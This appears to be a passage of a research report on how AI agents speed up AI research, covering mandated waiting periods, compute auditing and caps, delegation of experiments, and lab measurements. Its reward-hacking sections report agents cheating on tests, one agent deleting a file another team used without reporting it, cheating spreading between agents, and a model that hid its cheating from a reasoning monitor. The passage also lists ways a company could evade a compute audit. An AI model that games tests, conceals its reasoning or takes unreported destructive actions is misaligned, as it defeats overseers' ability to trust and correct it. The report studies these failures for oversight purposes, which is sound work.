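The calculation above treats release dates as fixed, but slower research would postpone the next model, which would in turn postpone the one after it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a model of AI development that includes this feedback. Lifland (2026) uses it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate how much two kinds of waiting period would delay two milestones. Both estimates assume that the wait applies throughout takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

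| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. A law that covered only big jumps in capability, as Amodei proposes, might achieve less.

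In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays aren't longer because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two", far longer than either delay.

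Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of takeoff from dangerous levels of capability. Six 14-day waits would then delay development by 84 days if all research stopped during each one, and by less in practice because some research will continue.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, likes the idea of a waiting period but would require a model to be public for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. Under this rule, Anthropic's new frontier models could not start the 90 days while the company withholds them from general release, as it does today.

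### Why six weeks shrinks to days

Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, much less than the estimates for the waits. However, Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The gap between six weeks and three days comes largely from the research that Anthropic continued. Suppose the researcher finds in December that putting the hardest examples last does save compute. Her method would have come too late for a model whose pretraining began in November, but the January run can use it, along with everything else the company learned in the meantime. The delayed model should therefore be better than one trained in November.

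Anthropic's researchers do go without the new model's help for six weeks. If the model would make research 1.2 times as fast, they do in 42 days what they could have done in 35 with it, so the company loses a week. The loss would be only 2 or 3 days if the model made research just 5 to 8% faster or so, or if the better starting point in January made up the difference. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but the same logic explains how a long delay to one model can be a short delay to research as a whole.

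Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about that too, since a company that releases its next model six weeks late could lose many customers to a rival. The pause probably hurts Anthropic's business more than it slows AI down, and it may hardly change when AI becomes dangerous.

Slowing the research itself would have a much larger effect. Lifland warns that if a company delays only its training runs, unused software improvements pile up and could cause a sudden burst of progress once training resumes. Other developers could also steal or copy those improvements during the wait.

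If Anthropic imposed the same delay when a new model would double the speed of research, it would lose 21 days rather than 7, before counting any catching up. Researchers still dispute whether small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models. If they are a poor guide, Anthropic will learn less between now and January than the estimate implies, and will lose more time to the delay.

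### Making the rules verifiable

So far the public mostly has Anthropic's word that it is keeping to these limits. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who could check some of its compliance. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more systematic approach, in which a company would account for all its computing power, publish how it divides that power and have an auditor check the result.

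The company would first log every job on its chips, recording who started it, when it ran and how many chip-hours it used. For internal uses of a model, the log would include the model's name and links to any research jobs the model launched. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, an estimate of the error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had counted as non-capabilities work.

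With such a log, an auditor could check a 14-day wait fairly directly. They would look up the day Anthropic finished training a model, find every internal use of it over the next 14 days, and follow the pointers to see whether any of those uses fed into capabilities research.

Finding uses that a company had left out of its log would be harder. Lifland notes that an auditor would have to account for all of the company's compute, because a restricted model could run on unlogged chips. A company could also get around the wait by doing the research with a publicly available version of the model and bringing the results back inside, or by using a competitor's model.

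Even an honest company could face disputes over which work counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's promise covers research *aimed* at improving capabilities. If an agent studying why a model misbehaves finds a way to make training more efficient, the work counts under Dean and Larsen's definition but arguably not under Anthropic's.

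Dean and Larsen want to use the disclosures mainly for a stronger limit, a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to put more durable rules in place. Unlike a waiting period, the cap might raise a company's revenue in the short run, since the freed chips could serve paying customers.

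elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate such caps as about as good as deployment lags (rules that make a company use older models for research) or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

A cap is probably also easier to audit. Dean and Larsen accept that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Under a cap, an error of that size would mean a company used somewhat more compute for capabilities research than it reported, but it could be a serious loophole in a wait, because the company needs only enough chips to run the forbidden model. If a company used a fifth of its compute to run AI researchers, as in the previous section's thought experiment, a hidden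 6% could run almost a third of them on the new model.

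## Why researchers hesitate to give agents consequential experiments

Even when a company lets researchers use its newest model, each researcher decides how much of an experiment to hand over to it. At Anthropic, agents write most of the code and run many experiments, but people still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. Executives could order staff to delegate more, but that wouldn't make researchers trust the agents' results.

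### What makes an experiment consequential

An experiment is consequential if the loss from a mistake would far exceed the work of setting it up. The most obvious reason for such a loss is that the experiment uses many chips. One wrong setting can waste a month of computing on 10,000 chips, and the team may wait a long time before it can try again.

Some experiments are hard to repeat for other reasons. A team may get only one chance to try a method before the next big training run starts. Other experiments change systems that many teams share. The researcher who wants to show a model its hardest examples last might have an agent edit the software that feeds data to every training job, and a mistake would ruin her colleagues' experiments as well as her own.

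An experiment that is cheap to run can also matter a great deal if the company bases a major decision on the result. If a one-day test persuades managers to reorder the training data for the next frontier model, and the agent misread the results, the mistake makes the frontier run worse.

### When delegation pays

The decision to delegate comes down to a comparison:

gain = labour saved − (added chance of failure × cost of failure)

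The labour saved is the value of the time the researcher would have spent on the experiment, minus the value of the time she spends checking the agent's work. The added chance of failure is the agent's failure rate minus her own, since people botch experiments too.

Suppose an agent saves $3,000 worth of a researcher's time and raises the chance of a useless result by 5 percentage points, and that a failure wastes the whole run. At the March rental price of an H100 chip, the calculation gives these results:

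| Run | Cost of the run | Added expected loss | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips for a day | $5,600 | $280 | $2,700 |
| 1,000 chips for a week | $395,000 | $19,700 | −$16,700 |
| 10,000 chips for 30 days | $16.9 million | $846,000 | −$843,000 |

With these invented numbers, delegation pays on any run that costs less than $60,000. On the largest run, it would pay only if the agent caused fewer than about one extra failure per 5,600 runs.

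Real cases are less extreme. A month-long run takes more staff time than a one-day test, so the agent might save $100,000 instead of $3,000. Teams also watch large runs closely. If they noticed failures a tenth of the way through on average, the added expected loss would fall to about $85,000, and an agent that saved $100,000 would be worth using. But watching doesn't catch silent errors, such as training examples in the wrong order.

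Keeping a person in charge also costs money, especially on the largest runs. If 10,000 chips sit idle for six hours because a job crashed while the engineer was asleep, the company loses $141,000. An agent that restarts the job from the last saved version usually risks only a few hours of work. So a company can sensibly let an agent restart a big run long before it lets the agent decide what the run should train.

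When a cheap experiment guides an expensive decision, the cost of a wrong result includes the cost of a wrong decision. If using an agent adds a 1% chance that a $5,600 test wrongly changes the $16.9 million run and ruins it, the expected loss is $169,000, about 30 times the price of the test. Repeating the test costs only another $5,600, so the researcher would do better to repeat it, ideally with separately written code, than to keep agents from running it.

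The calculation depends heavily on how much delegating to an agent raises the chance of failure, and nobody has published that figure for large experiments. If agents were more reliable than people, the figure would be negative, and delegation would be most valuable on the biggest runs.

### Anthropic's evidence on agents' judgement

Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions from everyday work by difficulty. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. A separate Claude model judges the sessions and counts one as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

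Some of the other 24% presumably ended well after a correction, so the agent's final failure rate may be lower than 24%. But if researchers keep for themselves the experiments they expect an agent to botch, 76% is too optimistic for those experiments. The judge could also miss an error that the engineer missed.

Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of what to do next with researchers' choices. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark, it picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. A Claude judge, given the outcome of the session, then decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better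 suggestion.

The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. That rose to 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's move had room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researcher. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A suggestion that matched the researcher's move presumably didn't count as better, so the models' advice wasn't necessarily worse in the other 80%.

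The two results give a rough idea of what would happen if the model made every decision. If one decision in five were a detour, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion about 29% of the time. Detours would have to make up more than two-thirds of all decisions for that share to pass 50%. A researcher can't use the model only for detours, because she doesn't know at the time that she is taking one.

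Anthropic ran the 127-moment test to check the judge for bias. A judge that always favoured Claude's suggestions would have scored the models far above 20%, so the result rules out constant favouritism but not a milder bias. The judge also had the outcome of the researcher's choice but could only estimate the outcome of the model's, which probably counted against the researcher in the detours and in her favour when her move was strong.

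The test comes closest to measuring the small decisions researchers make during a working day. Researchers can reverse most of these within an hour, so a model that is often right about them can be very useful and still be a poor choice to approve a month-long run.

### How often agents cheat

It is harder for a researcher to plan around an agent that makes a failed experiment look successful than around one that fails openly. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring system without doing the job. For example, an agent asked to show that a new training order saves compute could compare it with a badly tuned version of the old one.

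The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 20 models, the average rate over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

The category includes more than faking scores. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A researcher would fear the same behavior from an agent on a training cluster.

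The lowest of these rates is acceptable for a lot of work, but the risk grows with the number of runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra also cheated in 0.8% of research runs, independently each time, a researcher who gave it 100 experiments would have a 55% chance of getting at least one result produced by cheating. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate, the chance would be 98%. The incentives to cheat in research differ from those in Gray Swan's scenarios, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

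Cheating by AI agents can become more serious even if it doesn't become more frequent. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating in every frontier model it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and warned that more capable models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded in September that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly during cybersecurity tests, though it found no attempt at concealment.

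Agents often write down what they are doing, which makes some cheating easy to catch. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. Companies have to be careful about using this reasoning in training, because doing so can make cheating harder to detect. In one earlier experiment, researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked honest to a monitor, and under strong pressure the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

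### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work, and an agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

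When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not always keep agents that saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that saw the cheats went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission and can learn a method even from a rejected one. The agents had seen every correct solution fail, but the cheating code passed.

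The habit could also carry over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The gap almost closed when a new agent continued from the first one's notes instead of its full conversation, so passing on only notes may be a simple precaution. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that to 12, and a second to 2. But when the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

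These results probably overstate how often cheating would spread through a real research team. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a test that honest work could not pass. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that models might rank differently in other settings, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

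Research has many faulty tests. A benchmark with wrong answers rewards whichever agent learns to reproduce them. If that agent's score is then recorded in a shared log as the best so far, other agents have a reason to copy its method.

### Judging ideas on paper

Even an honest agent can choose badly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for chance. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

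With only 92 pairs, luck alone could move a score by about 10 percentage points in either direction. So the test can't show that newer models have become worse, and even the 60% score may have been partly luck. The test does suggest that research judgement hasn't improved along with other abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, so a low cheating rate evidently doesn't guarantee good research judgement.

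*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers similar evidence. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature as it stood in 2025, and the benchmark compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Experts also rated some of the proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a manager choosing between proposals quickly could mistake good presentation for likely success. However, the published papers had already been filtered, since failed human ideas seldom become papers, while the AI proposals had not.

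Models do much better when they can test their ideas and see a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used compute for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. The results may differ from those in *TASTE* because an agent with quick feedback can correct a poor first guess. A decision about a month-long run is more like *TASTE*, because the company has to judge the plan before seeing the result.

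### What researchers say about delegating

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers when agents could do little of this work. All of them expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging. They were right about that, but most underestimated the pace. Six expected AI mainly to assist people. The two most optimistic thought that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a plain-language description, and agents could do so after about two years.

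The researchers' reasons for distrusting agents have held up better than their forecasts. The four who discussed reliability all said that someone would have to check an unreliable agent's work, which could use up the time saved. One imagined asking an agent to test a method from a paper and being told that it had failed. The researcher asked whether you would conclude that the method doesn't work or think that "it's just the agent made a mistake."

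Suppose that 20 out of 100 ideas would work if tested properly, and that a botched test always looks like a failure. If the agent botches one test in ten, it reports 82 failures, including 2 good ideas. If it botches four in ten, it reports 88 failures, including 8 good ideas. These totals are similar, so the researcher can't tell a careful agent from a careless one by counting failures. To estimate how many good ideas were lost, she would have to repeat dozens of experiments or include some ideas she already knows will work.

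Two of Owen's interviewees worried about losing their understanding of the experiment. One argued that when you do something new, writing the code yourself and tracking each decision helps you work out later what went wrong. Two years later, an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier companies and four who had left such companies. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the difficulty was validation, since a model can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad. A PhD student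 added that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some of the company researchers pointed out that they had seen earlier objections fail firsthand. Company researchers also work for employers that benefit from optimism, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to take such jobs. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

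Both studies were mainly about what AI would be able to do, so they don't show how researchers decide what to hand over today. Staff surveys don't show this either. In its March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with AI, but a person can produce far more while still making every important decision. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence about risk, partly because of its size and wording and because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

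According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Either researchers have become more willing to delegate, or managers have pushed them to. The figures don't show how much of that work was consequential.

### Research projects that agents ran themselves

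Agents have already run whole research projects, which is the best argument against researchers' reluctance. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other.

Anthropic scored the strong model on a scale from 0%, where it only matches its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour.

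People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. An error in any single experiment would have cost little, and the agents could quickly see from the score whether an idea had worked. Delegation should work well under these conditions, and it did. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A company that relied on the result to change a large training run could have wasted far more than $18,000.

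In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) reported a broader success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Again, the agents had a measurable target and experiments that cost little to run.

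On narrower tasks, models can far outperform people. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model without breaking it. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making the code about 52 times as fast on average, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was, but doing this kind of work by hand is no longer a good use of a researcher's time.

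### Whether the reluctance is justified

Researchers have little reason left to hesitate over giving agents small experiments with a clear score. Companies can repeat these experiments cheaply, and agents have beaten experienced researchers at several of them. Distrust probably isn't holding back much of this work any more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic this autumn found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year.

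Researchers have better reasons to keep control of large runs and the decisions that lead to them. Agents' successes so far come from small models and quick feedback, and the one result that Anthropic describes trying at production scale didn't transfer cleanly. Models also still do poorly at judging a plan without running it. In a large run, even a modest added chance of failure outweighs the labour saved. This conclusion is provisional, because companies don't publish how often people botch large experiments. If researchers fail more often than they admit, agents don't have to be very good to match them.

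Researchers are probably too cautious about delegating some tasks within those runs. People can check an agent's work when it watches for crashes, restarts jobs or compares settings with the last version that worked, and an idle cluster is expensive. A team that refuses to delegate these tasks because the run is important is overestimating the damage a mistake could do.

Researchers may trust agents too much when the agents work in teams. Researchers who have watched a model behave well for months have mostly seen it work alone or under their supervision. Vaid's experiments suggest that this experience could be a poor basis for predicting what the same model does after reading a hundred other agents' submissions. The agents in the $18,000 project shared findings, and any company that wants to run research in parallel might have its agents do the same.

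### A record that would justify more trust

A company could replace much of this guesswork by recording how agents perform on the experiments researchers now keep for themselves. For cheap experiments, it could assign a random sample to agents and the rest to people. Otherwise the agents would get the easier work and look better than they are. Someone could then repeat some experiments from each group without knowing whether an agent or a person ran the original. This would directly measure the added chance of failure from using an agent.

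The company could also plant errors, such as a test set that has leaked into the training data, and count how often agents report them. It would need to test teams of agents as well as single agents.

Showing that failures are very rare takes a lot of data. If an agent completes *n* independent experiments without a serious failure, the company can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 experiments without a serious failure, and showing a rate below the 1 in 5,600 in the earlier calculation takes about 17,000. A company whose agents run hundreds of small tests a day could collect that many in a few months, but by then it might have a new model, to which part of the record would not apply.

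No company runs thousands of month-long experiments, so it would have to gather evidence about these differently. Before each large run, an agent could write down which plan it would choose, what result it expects and what would make it stop the run early, while people still made the decisions. Over a year or two, the company could compare the agent's forecasts with the outcomes and, if its researchers also wrote down forecasts, with theirs. This would show whether the agent can predict the results of large experiments from small ones, though not what would have happened under the plans the company rejected. Agents could then take over runs somewhat bigger than those they had already handled well, moving to larger ones only as their record grew.

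## What company measurements show about the combined effect

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI research had not become significantly faster overall, although AI was writing more than 75% of its production code. In late November, the lab's new chief said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Researchers at Anthropic think they produce about four times as much as they would without AI. If all of this is right, much of the extra output does not turn into faster progress. Friction is one of several possible explanations.

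### Google DeepMind's October finding

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google assessed how far AI has taken over machine-learning research. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though some parts of the work were becoming automated while people stayed involved. The qualification "end-to-end" is important because faster coding counts as acceleration only if better models arrive sooner.

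Google DeepMind tracks its progress with an internal capability index. Such an index combines scores on many tests into one number, so a company can compare new models with old ones even after the old tests have become too easy. The company's index had risen at a steady rate. If AI were making research much faster, the newest models should have scored above the trend set by earlier ones.

Argon scored above that line, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment. That is plausible, since its parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But the lab's use of agents grew in the same months, and we can't tell from one model's score how much each factor contributed.

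The company also had a stake in the result, because a large enough speedup would have crossed a threshold in its safety framework and could have led to a safety review and stronger security. There is no sign that this influenced the finding, but it is a reason for outsiders to check it.

### A person involved in 88% of code changes

The News International reports that the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement (presumably 75% or more) rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. Around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If both figures cover the same changes, at least about 79% of changes had that level of AI involvement and still needed repeated human input.

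The 88% is a share of changes, so it measures whether people took part, not how much time they spent. An engineer who types two short corrections counts the same as one who spends an afternoon rewriting the agent's code. Suppose a typical change used to take an engineer eight hours, and the 12% of changes without repeated guidance now take no human time at all:

| Human time on each guided change | Average over all changes | Human time is lower by a factor of |
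|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 55 |
| 1 hour | 53 minutes | 9 |
| 4 hours | 3.5 hours | 2.3 |
| 8 hours | 7 hours | 1.1 |

All four rows fit the 88% figure. It therefore can't show whether coding still takes up most of an engineer's day.

The figure is more useful as a sign of how often work can stall. If an agent needs guidance at two in the morning, the change may wait until someone gets to the office, even if giving it takes only a minute. The figure doesn't show whether people stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or because of a rule or habit, and only stepping in because of a rule or habit is friction.

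### Kavukcuoglu's account in November

In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, described model development as a loop. Researchers explore new data, architectures and algorithms, form hypotheses and run experiments, then use the results to train and select candidate models. In full recursive self-improvement, AI would do all of this and the new model would then start the next round.

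Google hasn't reached that point, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a Chinese article on the two interviews. But AI already carries out some experiments and training by itself, and agents control a share of Google's compute for developing Gemini. Kavukcuoglu expects that share to grow. The agents decide which experiments to run and manage their budgets, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026). The lab has not said how large the share is. It would amount to a trial project at 1%, but at 30% the agents would be one of the largest research groups in the company.

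Results from AlphaEvolve, an older Google system, give some idea of the size of AI's contribution. Gemini writes code, an automatic test scores it, and the system builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling method that freed an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also made one matrix operation in Gemini 23% faster, which cut training time by about 1%, so the operation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time originally. Saving 1% on a training run that costs billions is well worth doing, but the gain would be too small to notice in a capability index.

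Kavukcuoglu has not seen AI make a discovery on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture that replaced recurrent neural networks in language models. He thinks AI could make one, but he doesn't know whether self-improvement will keep speeding up or run into diminishing returns.

### Whether both accounts can be true

AI can be a major factor in progress even when progress isn't speeding up. If researchers find the easier ideas first, a lab needs more effort every year to keep the same pace. Suppose people alone used to add 10 points a year to the index but could now add only 7. If AI supplies the other 3, the index still rises 10 points a year, and AI is responsible for 30% of the gain.

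The two accounts also cover somewhat different periods. Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), and most came out after Google's October report. Kavukcuoglu's account came after all four releases.

More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, though, because a company can double its number of releases by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. Neon, the fourth model, scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, just one point above Gemini 4 Carbon. It improved more on cost and speed, with each task costing about 17% less and taking around 21 minutes instead of 36.

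The delay between research and release matters more. Kavukcuoglu said that his team had chosen the research directions now producing results six or seven months before the interview, which would be April or May, and that every Gemini generation builds on at least a year of work. The share of code changes with a high level of AI involvement was 44% in April and 91% by September. So the autumn's models came partly from a period when agents did much less, and the full effect of September's automation might not show up until spring 2027.

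That makes the October finding a weaker guide to the present, because the effect Google was looking for had barely had time to appear. It also makes Kavukcuoglu's claim a little harder to accept, because agents can't have chosen directions that people had already chosen in the spring, though they could have helped carry them out.

The accounts conflict most over Argon. If AI's help was a major reason for Argon's above-trend score, Google left something important out of its October explanation. But Kavukcuoglu, Google's AI chief, may have been thinking mainly of the later models. Agents may also have used some of the extra compute to run experiments, in which case he and Google were describing the same gain in different words.

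Kavukcuoglu had reasons to emphasize AI's role. In August, SemiAnalysis had written that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of becoming one again. Around that time, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was reportedly pushing teams to put more resources into recursive self-improvement, according to DeepTech深科技. Crediting much of the comeback to Brin's push made everyone involved look good. The October finding deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's account because it involved a measurement, while he gave no figure for how much AI had contributed.

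### Researchers' estimates of their own output

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out work they took on because it required less effort with agents.

Anthropic finds large gains plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the exact wording of the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It is also getting harder for employees to estimate how fast they would work without AI. One Anthropic employee said in May that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

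METR's best-known evidence of overestimation is a 2025 trial. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in codebases they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. If Anthropic's staff misjudged their time by the same ratio, fourfold output would really be about 2.7 times.

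However, there's no good reason to expect exactly the same error. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, which were far worse than today's agents, so the 19% figure is out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. The results pointed towards a speedup but were too uncertain to rule out no effect, partly because some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where it helped most. As the tools improve, it gets harder to find people willing to work without them, which makes this type of trial less reliable.

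Even if the fourfold gain in output is accurate, progress would speed up by less than that. Under the formula from the section on computing power, four times the labour with the same number of chips makes progress 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast, for values of r from −1 to 0.5. Anthropic also reports that its staff are producing an explosion of ideas, tools and simulations, far more than it has the capacity to pursue.

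### Why the benefit may arrive late

In a narrower internal study, cited by DeepTech深科技, OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate on research and development tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

A doubled success rate can increase the time saved by much more than a factor of two. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. She first gives it to an agent, spends half an hour on instructions and checking, and does the whole task herself if the agent fails. Her average time per task is then

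T = 0.5 + 3 × (1 − success rate)

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07 |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 75% | 1.25 hours | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 hours | 3.75 |

At March's success rate, the agent is barely worth using. By October it saves her almost a third of her time, and most of the potential gain is still to come. A sensible researcher would do better even in March by giving the agent only tasks it was likely to finish. But the pattern could help explain how a company might automate a lot of its work before research as a whole became noticeably faster.

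In November, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. The weakness of any such estimate is that nobody can observe how fast the lab would have moved without AI. Forecasters who rely on staff reports reproduce the staff's optimism, while those who rely on the lab's recent models may credit AI with gains that came from extra chips. AI could speed up research at one lab and not at another, so the estimate doesn't refute Google's finding.

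### How a steady line can hide a speedup

A modest speedup takes a long time to show up in a capability index. Suppose the index rises by *g* points a month, individual models typically land σ points above or below the trend, and research takes *L* months to reach a model. If research suddenly becomes *m* times as fast, a new model will on average be two typical deviations above the old trend after

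t = L + 2σ / ((m − 1) × g)

With a rise of 1 point a month, a typical deviation of 2 points and a delay of six months, that gives:

| Research becomes faster by a factor of | Months until the gap is clear |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 46 |
| 1.2 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 |

In a hypothetical example, a lab whose research became 50% faster in April 2026 would not have clear evidence of it until June 2027, though it could spot the change sooner by comparing several new models at once. Still, Google's steady trend is much better evidence against a large speedup that began a year or two ago than against a moderate one that began this spring.

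Growth in chips can also hide a change in how fast methods improve. Suppose a company's training compute triples every year, better methods also triple what it gets from each chip, and the index rises by the same amount every time the product of the two doubles. If AI then speeds up progress in methods by 50%, the index will rise only 25% faster, because half of its growth comes from chips, which AI hasn't affected. If compute only doubles that year, the index will rise just 7% faster than before, which would be hard to notice on a chart.

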